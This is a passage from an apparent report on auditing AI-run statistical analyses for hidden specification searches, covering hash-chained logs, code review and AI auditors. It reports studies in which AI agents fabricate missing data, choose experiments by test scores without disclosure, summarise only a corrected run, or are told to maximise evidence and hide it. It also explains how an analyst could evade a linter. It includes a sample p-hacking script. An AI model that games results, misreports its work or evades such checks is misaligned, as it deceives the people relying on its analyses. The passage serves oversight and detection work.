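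These standards suit an auditor who traces a result back to its sources, which do not include discarded analyses. The city's estimate traces back to entry 11, the second script and the data, but not to entry 7. A provenance file can therefore be accurate and complete for the reported number and still omit 47 specifications. To find them, the auditor has to read the log from the first entry onward.

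### Chaining the entries

A log on the user's computer is a file that the user can edit. A hash chain makes an edit detectable by including the fingerprint of each entry in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) together with entry i)

The chain begins with an agreed starting value, h(0). Suppose that someone at the city changes entry 7 from "48 models fitted" to "1 model fitted". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets these values (invented and shortened):

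| Entry | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 51d0 | 51d0 |
| 7 | a83e | 0c97 |
| 8 | 4f12 | e6b5 |
| 12 | 9b7c | 27da |

If the editor changed only the text, entry 7 no longer matches its stored fingerprint, a83e. If the editor also replaced a83e with 0c97, the check fails at entry 8 instead, because that entry's stored fingerprint was calculated from the old value. To remove every error, the editor has to recalculate all the fingerprints from 7 to 12. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, and the file then passes every internal check.

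The last fingerprint is now 27da instead of 9b7c. An auditor can detect the change only if someone outside the city's control received 9b7c beforehand, so the city has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body, such as the tax office.

The city should also deposit the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the city could delete everything from entry 7 onwards and the remaining six entries would look like an intact log.

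Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, which has no successor. It exposed every change in the order of events but no forks, in which someone writes two different continuations of the same log and shows each to a different person. When the recorder also sealed each batch of 100 events with a joint fingerprint, the system caught all edits and deletions. It caught forks only after the recorder published the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls.

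Publishing this way would cost a projected $2.30 for 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend it mainly for organisations that have not agreed on who should hold the fingerprints. The city and the tax office have agreed on someone, so an automatic message containing one fingerprint and one number would be enough.

A deposited fingerprint can reveal only changes made to the log after the deposit. If the city deposits just one, at the end of the project, it can edit the log first. The harness should therefore send a fingerprint after every command, or at least every few minutes, while the analyst is working.

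A hash chain protects only what the software wrote into the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept by a program outside the harness revealed all 28.

### Sessions that are not in the log

Even if the harness recorded every event in the city's log, the chain is intact, and the tax office received each fingerprint in time, the city could have run another five sessions on a laptop or under an employee's private account and submitted the log it liked best. This is the hardest gap in an execution log to close, because the log contains no evidence of the other sessions.

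Zhao proves that no examination of the log can establish whether it is complete. The city may have run only the sessions in the log, or it may also have run five more elsewhere. The log would be exactly the same in both cases, so any rule for reading it must return the same answer. "Complete" would be wrong if the city ran the extra sessions, and "incomplete" would be wrong if it didn't. A rule that is never wrong can therefore only return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains do not change this, because an unlogged session does not alter them.

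The proof also indicates that a second record would help, provided the city does not write it and a hidden session would leave a trace in it. Auditors of company accounts do something similar when they ask a bank to confirm a balance.

Central data access provides the strongest record of this kind. The tax office could keep the pay data on its own server, have every AI analyst work there, and log each session itself. Someone would then check the office's log against the city's for sessions that appear in only one of them. If the office's log shows four sessions with the pay columns open and the city's shows three, the city has to explain the fourth, which may be innocent. Each person and each agent needs a separate login, because if several people share one, the auditor may never find out who opened the session.

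This record is complete only while the data stay on the server. If anyone can download the pay columns, the server cannot log the analyses they run elsewhere. Nobody controls access to public data, so the same problem applies to them. A server without internet access also needs a model that can run on it, and Brueckner and colleagues warn that very small local models cannot yet manage analyses with several steps.

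Usage records are weaker but easier to obtain. AI providers bill by the token, and K-Dense BYOK, for instance, records the tokens used in every run. If the city's log accounts for 1.4 million tokens but the provider billed its account for 9 million in the same month, an auditor can ask about the difference. The bill does not show what the other tokens were used for or cover other accounts, and a model run on the user's own computer produces no bill.

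The auditor depends on a signed declaration for anything the records miss. In it, an official states that the log covers every analysis of the data, by anyone, on any machine or account. Signing makes the official responsible for asking colleagues about forgotten trial runs. If the log still omits an analysis, the official has signed a false statement, though this won't stop someone who is willing to lie.

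Such a declaration is useful only if it is specific enough for someone to show that it is false. Zhao's requirements for a claim that an auditor can check translate to the city's case like this:

| Element | Entry for the city |
|---|---|
| Policy | Every analysis that combines the pay data with the lottery result appears in the execution log |
| Actions and period | All sessions, by people or AI systems, from the release of the pay columns to publication |
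| Records and who writes them | Execution log (the harness); access log (the tax office); usage statement (the AI provider) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if another record shows an analysis that is missing from the execution log; supported if the access log covers every possible session and all of them match; otherwise undecidable |

One unlogged analysis is enough to contradict the claim that a log is complete, but supporting that claim requires a record in which every session must appear. For a city that uses downloaded data, the verdict will usually be "undecidable". Its auditor should report that verdict and state which record is missing, rather than write that the log was complete.

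### Storage, confidential data and long logs

The log needs little storage if the software avoids duplicates. In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log, so 100,000 events would need about 51 megabytes. Full copies of the context take up more, because each model call usually contains all the text before it. If every step adds 8 kilobytes, 100 full copies come to about 40 megabytes, whereas the additions alone come to 0.8 megabytes. Saving only the additions is safe as long as the log also records when the harness removes or summarises earlier text. The pay file can stay with the tax office, and the log needs only its fingerprint.

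Confidentiality causes more difficulty. When the AI analyst prints the first rows of the pay file to check the columns, the earnings of the people in those rows enter both the output and the context, and a full log preserves them. The city could keep the full log on the tax office's server and let auditors read it there. It could also encrypt the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and calculate the chain from fingerprints. An auditor can check the whole chain without reading any contents, then receive the keys to particular events. Destroying the keys later makes the contents unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data-protection law.

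In an audit for selective reporting, the auditor should choose which log entries to unlock, because the city could unlock the final regression and withhold the analyses that led to it. The log should leave the type, time and script fingerprint of every entry readable so that the auditor can make that choice. Scripts rarely contain personal data, so the city can usually disclose all of them.

A complete log is too long for most people to read, and keyword searches can return mostly irrelevant matches. In one of the incidents that Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated, a text search for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search by named field returned only the relevant one. They wrote the questions themselves and used a single log, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. For statistical work, the useful fields would be the outcome, sample, covariates,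 estimate and p-value of every fitted model. An AI auditor can also do a first reading of the log.

The harness cannot fill in those fields from the commands alone, because entry 7 is a single command that fitted 48 models. The tax office could install a modified regression package that adds a line to the log for each model it fits. An analyst could still bypass it by calculating the regression with ordinary matrix algebra, and only the saved script would show this.

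## Reviewing the code for undisclosed searches

The reviewer of the city's report, whether a statistician or an AI auditor, has to re-run the saved code, read the final script for signs of a search, compare that script with earlier versions, and compare everything that was run with the plan. The first two steps require only the finished folder, but the last two also require the execution log and the plan.

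### Re-running the code and tracing the numbers

The reviewer starts with a machine that contains only the raw data, the scripts and the software the analyst declared. Before running anything, the reviewer removes any results files from the folder, because a script may simply read an old `results.csv` and print its contents. The reviewer then reruns everything and compares the new output with the old.

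The reviewer should re-run the script rather than have the AI analyst repeat the analysis. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) point out that language models can give different output even at settings meant to prevent this. Their proposal for AI agents in the earth sciences, *From FAIR to AWARE*, recommends aiming for code, software and data that together give the same results within a stated tolerance. For the city's regression, the tolerance could be the last printed digit.

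Human researchers' code has often failed at this stage. Samuel and Mietchen studied biomedical notebooks, and by the counts that Brueckner and colleagues cite, under 12% of those with installable software ran to the end. Of the notebooks that did, 73% gave the original result.

Coding agents can now do much of this work. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026) summarises a benchmark by Alizadeh and colleagues with 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex got 62.1%. But an audit has to reproduce every number in a paper, and Claude Code got all of a paper's tasks right for only 78.0% of papers, and Codex for only 35.8%. An agent that repairs a broken script should list each repair so that the reviewer knows how the script differs from the analyst's.

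Next, the reviewer traces each number in the report to an output, and from there to the line of code that produced it. For the city's report, the result might look like this:

| Statement in the report | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training raised pay by $100 a month | Regression output | Matches |
| p = 0.03 | Regression output | Matches |
| 1,530 applicants | Regression output | Matches |
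| A gain of 5% | $100 divided by `average_pay = 2000`, typed into the script | Hard-coded; the analyst has to show where 2,000 came from |
| Men and women gained equally | None | No analysis supports it |

A reviewer can test for a hard-coded estimate by shuffling the column that records who won a place and running the script again. An estimate calculated from the data will change, so one that stays the same was typed in. Re-running the script on the original data does not expose a hard-coded estimate, because the script prints the same value every time whether it was calculated or typed in.

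Invented data are harder to spot. Kuznetsov and colleagues saw agents fill in missing variables with random numbers after a download failed. If such a script sets a seed, it gives identical results on every run, so rerunning it won't reveal the problem. Reviewers therefore have to trace the data back to the raw file and check that the file's fingerprint matches the one the tax office holds.

The trace should also cover units. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They compared each report with its execution log line by line, and nearly all matched. But five runs gave a hazard ratio (which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups) of 1.075, while the published figure was 1.434. Claude had calculated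 the ratio for each extra letter a patient could read on an eye chart, and the original researchers had calculated it for every five letters. The two figures agree, since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, but someone who compared them directly would think Claude had found a much weaker effect.

Even a perfect re-run provides no evidence about whether the analyst selected the result from several. A script with one regression gives p = 0.03 whether the analyst planned that regression or picked it from 48. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the agents had to submit such a script, which reproduced one result out of 100.

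### Signs of a search in the final script

An analyst who has not tidied up may leave the search in the code. The search at entry 7 of the city's log could have come from this script, which fits all 48 specifications and prints one p-value:

```
 1  import itertools
 2  import pandas as pd
 3  import statsmodels.formula.api as smf
 4
 5  data = pd.read_csv("pay.csv")
 6  outcomes = ["pay_m6", "pay_m12", "pay_year"]
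 7  samples = {
 8      "everyone": data,
 9      "ages 25-54": data[data.age.between(25, 54)],
10      "complete records": data.dropna(),
11      "without top 1%": data[data.pay_before <= data.pay_before.quantile(0.99)],
12  }
13  covariates = ["", "+ age + sex", "+ age + sex + education",
14                "+ age + sex + education + pay_before"]
15
16  best_p, tried = 1.0, 0
17  for y, s, x in itertools.product(outcomes, samples, covariates):
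18      fit = smf.ols(f"{y} ~ won_place {x}", samples[s]).fit(cov_type="HC2")
19      tried += 1
20      if fit.pvalues["won_place"] < best_p:
21          best_p, best_sample = fit.pvalues["won_place"], s
22
23  print(f"{tried} models fitted, smallest p = {best_p:.2f} ({best_sample})")
```

Line 17 goes through every combination of outcome, sample and covariates, as many legitimate scripts do. Line 20 reveals the search because it uses the p-value to decide which result to keep. Line 21 then overwrites the previous best, so the script has discarded 47 of the 48 results by the time line 23 prints the remaining one. The words "48 models fitted" make this search easy to spot, but the analyst could delete them without affecting anything else.

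A legitimate robustness check can use the same loop:

```
rows = []
for y, s, x in itertools.product(outcomes, samples, covariates):
    fit = smf.ols(f"{y} ~ won_place {x}", samples[s]).fit(cov_type="HC2")
    rows.append({"outcome": y, "sample": s, "covariates": x,
                 "people": int(fit.nobs),
                 "estimate": fit.params["won_place"],
                 "p": fit.pvalues["won_place"]})
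pd.DataFrame(rows).to_csv("all_results.csv", index=False)
```

What this script keeps doesn't depend on the results, and it saves 48 rows in a fixed order. The reviewer still has to check that the report includes all 48. The analyst could later sort `all_results.csv` by p-value and report only the top row, which would be an undisclosed search that doesn't appear in this script.

Other signs are more ambiguous:

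| Sign | Example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loop over subgroups or cut-offs | Every lower age limit from 18 to 30 | Checking that the result does not depend on one limit |
| Loop over seeds | Bootstrap standard errors with seeds 1 to 200 | Checking that they are stable |
| Filter on p-values | The script saves only rows with p below 0.05 | Shortening a long table |
| Sorting by effect size | The script sorts the estimates and prints the first | Finding an extreme case to check for errors |
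| Stopping on success | The loop ends at the first p-value below 0.05 | Few come to mind |
| Overwritten results | Six models in a row, all stored as `fit`, and only the last printed | Habit |
| Unexplained constants | Ages 25 to 54; a pay limit of $9,350 | An official definition |

The reviewer can test an unexplained constant by changing it slightly. The city's analyst can easily justify limiting the data to ages 25 to 54, a common definition of prime working age. But if p rises from 0.03 to 0.20 when the range becomes 24 to 55, the result depends on leaving out the few people aged 24 and 55, and the reviewer should ask when the analyst chose the limits.

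When Asher and colleagues got coding agents to search for significant results, the agents wrote nested loops over analytic choices and ranked the results by significance. This description comes from the page for *p-hacking-skills* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The free package runs specification searches for research and teaching.

A search can be much smaller than these loops and still succeed. The package's developers simulated data with no effect, which could be analyzed using 25,920 possible specifications. One of their procedures starts from the planned specification, changes one choice at a time and stops once p is below 0.05. It reported a significant result 64% of the time while fitting only about 25 specifications. An AI analyst could do the same by making about 25 small edits to a script, without ever writing a loop.

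A reviewer can sometimes spot a suspicious regression in a script that fits only one model, because it combines parts that do not belong together, such as a bias-corrected estimate and a conventional standard error. The developers also simulated a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a threshold, such as an income limit for a benefit. Some methods correct the estimate for bias, which makes it less certain, so the standard error has to grow as well. Although there was no effect in the simulation, 18% of specifications were significant when the corrected estimate came with a conventional standard error, compared with 1% when it came with the matching one. These rates come from the developers' own tests on simulated data and may differ elsewhere.

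Software can scan scripts for such patterns, but PyPI's page rightly calls this "a screen, not a verdict". A scan for `pvalues` finds line 20 of the search script, but it also flags the honest loop. It misses an analyst who ranks results by the estimate divided by its standard error, which gives nearly the same order as ranking by p-value.

### Comparing script versions

The AI analyst in the city's log replaced its search script with one that fits a single model. With both versions, the reviewer can use a standard comparison program to list the lines that changed. The most important ones would be these, where a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign a new one:

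```
- for y, s, x in itertools.product(outcomes, samples, covariates):
-     fit = smf.ols(f"{y} ~ won_place {x}", samples[s]).fit(cov_type="HC2")
-     if fit.pvalues["won_place"] < best_p:
+ fit = smf.ols("pay_m12 ~ won_place + age + sex + education",
+               samples[args.ages]).fit(cov_type="HC2")
```

The new version takes the age group from the command line through `args.ages`. This is good programming practice, but the script alone no longer determines the specification, so the reviewer also needs the commands from the log.

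Comparing versions is most useful when the analyst never wrote a loop. In another invented session, the log contains four versions, each of which fits one model:

| Saved at | Change | Output before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02 | First version, as planned: everyone, all four covariates | None |
| 11:05 | Corrects the name of a column | Error message |
| 11:09 | Removes previous earnings from the covariates | p = 0.21 |
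| 11:14 | Restricts the sample to ages 25 to 54 | p = 0.11 |

The final script gives p = 0.03. Of the signs listed in the earlier table, only the age range in the last version appears in any of the four files, and it is easy to justify. Yet the analyst tried three specifications and stopped at the first significant one. If the tests were independent and the training had no effect, that procedure would produce a false positive up to 14% of the time.

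The last column shows the reviewer which changes to ask about. The correction at 11:05 followed an error message and could not have depended on an estimate. The analyst made the changes at 11:09 and 11:14 after seeing results that were not significant. There may be a good reason for each, but the analyst has to give it, and a reason logged before 11:09 would count for far more than one written afterwards.

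Notebooks are harder to compare, because an analyst can edit and re-run one cell many times and save the file once. Jupyter notebooks do number each execution, so if the cells in a finished notebook are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 57, someone ran code 53 times in between. But the numbers start again from 1 when the analyst restarts the notebook, so consecutive numbers don't rule out earlier runs.

Wu and colleagues found a small case of an unreported attempt. Claude's plan treated eyesight as a continuous measure, but its script treated eyesight as categorical and crashed. Claude corrected the script, reran it and summarised only the second run. Nothing suggests that Claude was looking for a better result, and the numbers were the corrected script's real output, but someone who received only the summary would not have known about the first attempt. No published experiment seems to have measured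 how often reviewers catch a deliberate search by comparing versions.

### Matching what ran against the plan

The reviewer now has a list of specifications from the final script, its earlier versions and the commands in the log. The reviewer compares each with the plan and gives it one of three labels:

| Label | Rule | Example from the city's 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Every field matches the plan | Pay after twelve months, everyone, all four covariates |
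| Deviation | The report offers it as the answer to the planned question, but at least one field differs | Pay after twelve months, ages 25 to 54, without previous earnings |
| Exploratory | Everything else, including robustness checks that the plan does not mention | Pay after six months, and 45 others |

The list should also show which results the report includes. Here the report includes the result that deviates from the plan and omits the planned one, so the reviewer asks for the planned result before looking at any of the other 46.

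A regression can match the plan on the main fields but treat missing data differently. The regression function in the search script drops anyone with a blank field without warning, whereas the city's plan calls for filling in missing earnings. If 90 applicants have no record of previous earnings, the supposedly planned regression covers only 2,310 people and deviates from the plan. A program that compares only column names would miss this, but a reviewer can catch it by comparing the number of applicants in the regression with the number expected in the plan.

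Counting the fields that differ from the plan also helps. In the package developers' simulation, 1,268 of the 25,920 specifications (4.9%) were significant by chance. The closest of these to the planned analysis differed from it in three choices: how to define the outcome, which fixed effects to include and how to calculate the standard errors. That is one simulated dataset, and the city's reported result differs from its plan in only two fields. Even so, a significant result that differs from the plan in several fields is a reason to suspect a search if no specification closer to the plan is significant.

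Many deviations are simply mistakes. Wu and colleagues gave Claude a written plan in nine runs, eight of which finished. The plan excluded the number of eye injections from the regression and gave the reason, but Claude often included the variable. Four of the eight runs gave a hazard ratio between 1.22 and 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the published analysis, and Wu and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to the extra variable in at least two of them. In nine other runs, Claude first wrote its own plan. The most detailed of those plans also excluded the number of injections, but the code that followed included it.

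The repeated runs also made identical mistakes. When Claude was following its own plan, all six runs in two of its three working modes used a strict "greater than" where the original analysis had included the boundary value, and so lost the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. The city can test its plan, as suggested earlier, by having several fresh runs write the analysis and looking for differences. But runs of the same model can share an error, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a mistake. The reviewer still has to compare the code with the plan, or have a different model write one of the analyses.

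### Counting the specifications

A reviewer can easily compare three versions of a short script by hand, but a large experiment can produce thousands of files. Asher and colleagues had 640 sessions to assess, so they used one language model to count the specifications in the code and a second to check the count. Such a count is meaningful only if there is a rule for when two specifications are distinct.

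A reviewer can count two regressions as distinct if they differ in any of the choices that make up a specification. Changing the standard-error formula then creates a new specification, but renaming a variable or changing a chart does not. A regression run twice counts once, as does a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, even though the computer fits 1,000 regressions.

A model that reads code can get the count wrong in several ways:

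| Mistake | Example | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Counting regression commands instead of repetitions | The search script contains one such command in a loop | 1 instead of 48 |
| Multiplying loop lengths when choices coincide | If no record has a blank field, "complete records" and "everyone" are the same sample | 48 instead of 36 |
| Counting code that never runs | An old function that nothing calls any more | Too high |
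| Counting each script version separately | The same regression appears in four files | 4 instead of 1 |
| Overlooking command-line options | One script, run with four age groups | 1 instead of 4 |

Two models can report the same total but count different specifications, so each should list its specifications, with one row per specification and one column per choice. Suppose one model lists all 48 and the other lists 36 because it treated two identical samples as one. The lists share 36 of the 48 rows, or 75%, and the other 12 rows all use one of the identical samples, which shows why the totals differ. For a large collection of scripts, a researcher would report how often the two models gave the same total and how much their lists overlapped.

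The second model should make its own list before it is given the first model's, since the first list can influence the second. Two models can still make the same mistake, so a person should count the specifications by hand in a random sample of scripts, including some long ones. A 10% error rate on short scripts is tolerable, but missing a single loop can mean counting thousands of specifications as one.

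If the code still runs, the reviewer can avoid much of this guesswork by running it with a modified regression package that logs every model, like the one the tax office could install. For the city's search script, this produces 48 records, and a program can then remove the duplicates. The method covers only the versions of the code that the reviewer has.

Robustness checks also raise the total number of specifications, so the reviewer should compare it with the number of results in the report. A total of 48 leaves nothing undisclosed if the report includes all 48 results, but it needs an explanation if the report includes only one.

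### Checks before the code runs

A review of finished work finds problems only after the analyst has seen the results. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose checking an agent's code before it runs. A linter, a program that reads code without executing it, would look for known mistakes. In the earth sciences, these include averaging over a map without allowing for the smaller grid cells near the poles, and combining dates from different calendars. The linter would also flag results that someone typed in as numbers. If it rejected the code, the agent would receive an explanation and have to fix the code.

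The linter is one of several layers. Approved functions would make the correct method the default, and an agent would have to bypass them explicitly, which would leave an entry in the log. Other checks would test intermediate results while the code ran, for example by looking for new missing values after a step. In one run in the study by Wu and colleagues, Claude mistakenly split the patients' histories into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised a measure of how well the model ranked patients from 0.749 to 0.867. The output looked normal, but a limit on the number of rows would have stopped the script.

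These proposals target scientific errors, not specification searches, but the city could adapt them. Its linter could block any script in which a p-value controls a loop, a filter or a sort. It could also compare each regression with the plan file and allow an unplanned one to run only if the analyst had labelled it exploratory. The regression would then be labelled before it produced a result, which a later review cannot ensure.

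Explaining why a script failed the check can also show an AI analyst how to get past it. If the linter rejects sorting by p-value, the analyst's next version may sort by the estimate divided by its standard error. The log should therefore keep rejected scripts. A revised script that does the same thing with different code is stronger evidence of a search than the original, which the analyst might have written without thinking.

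Limits on the analyst's tools are harder to circumvent. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an evaluation by Zhou and colleagues, in which language models solved about 5% of tasks on the first attempt when they wrote their own code, and 82% when they could use only validated tools. The evaluation covered seven hydrology tasks and measured correctness, not honesty. The city could provide one function that runs the planned regression with no options, and another that runs any other analysis and adds the result to a list for publication. This would work only if the analyst could not run other code on the pay data.

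Kuznetsov and colleagues developed some of their checks after seeing agents make mistakes, but they don't report how many errors the linter catches or how often it rejects sound code. They recommend measuring the rate of plausible but wrong results before anyone extends such a system. The city could measure something similar for specification searches by planting known searches among ordinary robustness checks in test scripts.

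### Searches that leave no trace in the code

An analyst can choose a specification without fitting a model, for instance after printing the average pay of winners and losers at each date. Printing these averages is a normal part of exploring data, and many analysts delete the line of code afterwards. A reviewer who finds the line can tell that the analyst could have seen the gap in pay, but not whether the gap influenced the choice of specification.

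Part of the search may also have happened before the first script in the folder was run. If someone built `pay.csv` in another program, tried several ways of treating second jobs and saved the most favourable version, the analysis script only reads the result. The reviewer can trace the file further back by asking for the original payroll records and the code that converted them.

A user may search the data elsewhere and then put a choice from that search, such as the age limits, in the prompt. The AI analyst will then write a short, clean script, and every version in its log will contain the same specification. A reviewer can see from the prompt that the user supplied the age limits, but not why the user chose them.

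Reviewing the code also doesn't check the verdict in the summary. A script can print all 48 results, and the report can include every one, while the summary describes mixed results as support for the programme. To check the verdict, the reviewer has to compare the summary with the plan's decision rule.

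## Using AI models as auditors

A statistician can take a day to carefully review one script, its earlier versions and its execution log, while AI analysts produce reports much faster. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses for a single paper, which would have taken one person well over two years of full-time work to review at an hour each. They judged a full human review impractical and used an AI auditor.

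An AI auditor is usually the same kind of language model as the analyst, with different instructions. It receives the report, often together with the scripts and the execution log, and a description of the faults to look for. Some auditors only read this material, while others can also run code. The auditor returns a verdict and its reasons. For the city's report, a useful reply might look like this:

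```
question:     Did the analyst pick the reported result from several
              and leave the others out?
verdict:      yes
evidence:     log entry 7 ("48 models fitted, smallest p = 0.03");
              analysis.py, version 3fa9, lines 17-21
report:       one result; no mention of other specifications
not checked:  analyses outside this log
```

A person can confirm this finding in a few minutes by opening the log and the script at the places it cites. Without the evidence line, they would have to repeat the audit.

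Early AI auditors were often wrong. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could judge if the findings of 112 social science papers were reproducible from their data and code, and the best agent was 36.6% accurate. Later experiments used other tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but these experiments show which material an auditor needs and which faults it tends to miss.

### Four faults in two AI research systems

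In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out machine-learning research from first idea to finished paper. They invented a task that no model could have memorised. A program has to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

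In this kind of research, a method learns from training data, the researcher compares versions of it on validation data, and the test data stay unused until the end, like the sealed half of the city's applicants. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

| Fault | How they tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods) | The system picked 4 of 20 datasets that differed in difficulty | With the best previous scores on display, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest group, against 18% without them; Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list |
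| Data leakage, where test data influence the training | They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method should be right at most about 80% or 70% of the time | No leakage, but both systems sometimes used part of the data or made up a new dataset without saying so in the paper |
| Metric misuse | They offered two equally valid measures of success, one of which looked worse on the test data | No preference for the flattering measure, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first |
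| Post-hoc selection | They reversed the test scores of competing experiments | Both systems favoured experiments with good test scores |

The last fault most resembles a specification search. Both systems run several experiments and use a built-in scoring step to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A scoring step that ignored the test data would have kept choosing the same experiment.

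Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation scores in 78.5% of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the share of trials in which it chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49%. Such systems search through test results without the user asking them to, and the finished paper may not mention it.

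### What an auditor can detect from the paper and from the log

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half of them faulty. When a fault was rare or absent, they planted it by editing the projects, for instance changing the code so that the training data included the test data and altering the log to match. They told the auditor, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, which fault to look for and gave it rules for recognising that fault. It assessed each project from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code together.

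| Fault | Faulty projects flagged, paper alone | Sound projects flagged, paper alone | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

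The verdicts were right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Kuznetsov and colleagues report 55% and 82% for what appears to be the same experiment, perhaps from another version of the paper. Either pair of figures supports the recommendation by Luo and colleagues that journals should require logs and code for AI-generated research.

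They also report F1 scores, which combine two rates. Recall is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags, and precision is the share of flagged projects that really are faulty:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When given logs and code, the auditor flagged 67 of the 100 projects with post-hoc selection and 27 of the 100 sound ones. Recall is 67%, precision is 67/94, or 71%, and F1 is 0.69. Across all four faults, F1 rose from 0.48 with the paper alone to 0.75 with the full record. An auditor that flagged every project would have an F1 of 0.67 on these examples, so 0.75 is a modest result.

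Post-hoc selection was also the fault the auditor missed most often. With the logs and code, it caught twice as many cases but raised no fewer false alarms. A newer model might do better, and an auditor without a hint about which fault to look for might do worse.

### What a flag means when few reports are faulty

Half of the projects in that experiment were faulty, but the share among real reports may be much smaller. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 reports from AI analysts and 10% of them involve a hidden specification search. If the ministry's auditor performs as in the post-hoc selection test, it flags 67 of those 100 reports and 243 (27%) of the other 900. Only 67 of the 310 flags, or 22%, are correct.

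| Reports with a hidden search | Hidden searches flagged | Hidden searches missed | Honest reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 335 | 165 | 135 | 71% |
| 100 (10%) | 67 | 33 | 243 | 22% |
| 20 (2%) | 13 | 7 | 265 | 5% |

The auditor is equally good in all three rows, and only the base rate, the share of reports with the fault, differs. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

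b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 10% of reports hide a search, a flagged report has a 22% chance of hiding one, and a report with a clean verdict has about a 5% chance. The ministry could use the flags to decide which reports to examine first, but should not reject a report or accuse anyone because of a flag. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7%.

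Overall accuracy is not very informative here. This auditor would classify about 72% of the 1,000 reports correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify about 90% correctly and find no searches. Suppliers of auditing software should therefore state recall and the false-alarm rate separately for each fault.

False alarms can also harm a researcher's reputation. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a case from a large project to reproduce papers from another conference. The organisers had to withdraw their claim that a result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

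### An audit of almost 5,000 analyses

Bertran and colleagues used their auditor to filter out bad analyses. Their AI analysts worked on three datasets: red cards and skin colour in football, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and surveys on television news and political views. The study used four models and five versions of the instructions. The first version was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as implausible, and the third described it as plausible. The fourth told the analyst to search widely for support, make the most favourable defensible specification its main result and select supportive robustness checks. The fifth and strongest also told the analyst to maximise the evidence by any means and keep this out of the report.

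The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. The neutral, sceptical and optimistic instructions led to almost the same failure rate, between 21% and 23%, but many more runs failed when the instructions asked for confirmation:

| Analyst | Failed, neutral instructions | Failed, told to seek confirmation | Failed, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
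| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 53% | 57% |

Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the differences in results between analysts given different instructions, most clearly in the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues show the narrowing only in charts and don't state its size. Among the runs that passed, analysts with confirmation-seeking instructions still supported the hypothesis more often. In the programming and football data, they also still tended to report smaller p-values.

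The failure rates help explain what remained, because 43% of the runs with the strongest instructions passed. Runs with these instructions were about two and a half times as likely to fail as neutral ones, which is almost exactly the ratio between faulty and sound projects in Luo and colleagues' post-hoc selection test (67% to 27%). The comparison is rough, since Bertran and colleagues' auditor also failed runs for ordinary errors, and an analyst told to search may not have done so.

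The auditor's scoring sheet may be part of the problem. The paper mentions 13 dimensions but prints 12, among them the choice of estimand, the treatment of uncertainty and the clarity of the report. None of the 12 covers whether the analyst ran other analyses, picked one result and left the rest out of the report. The sheet may even reward selective reporting, because it gives full marks for robustness to "multiple thoughtful checks with consistent conclusions", and an analyst can meet that standard by omitting the inconsistent checks.

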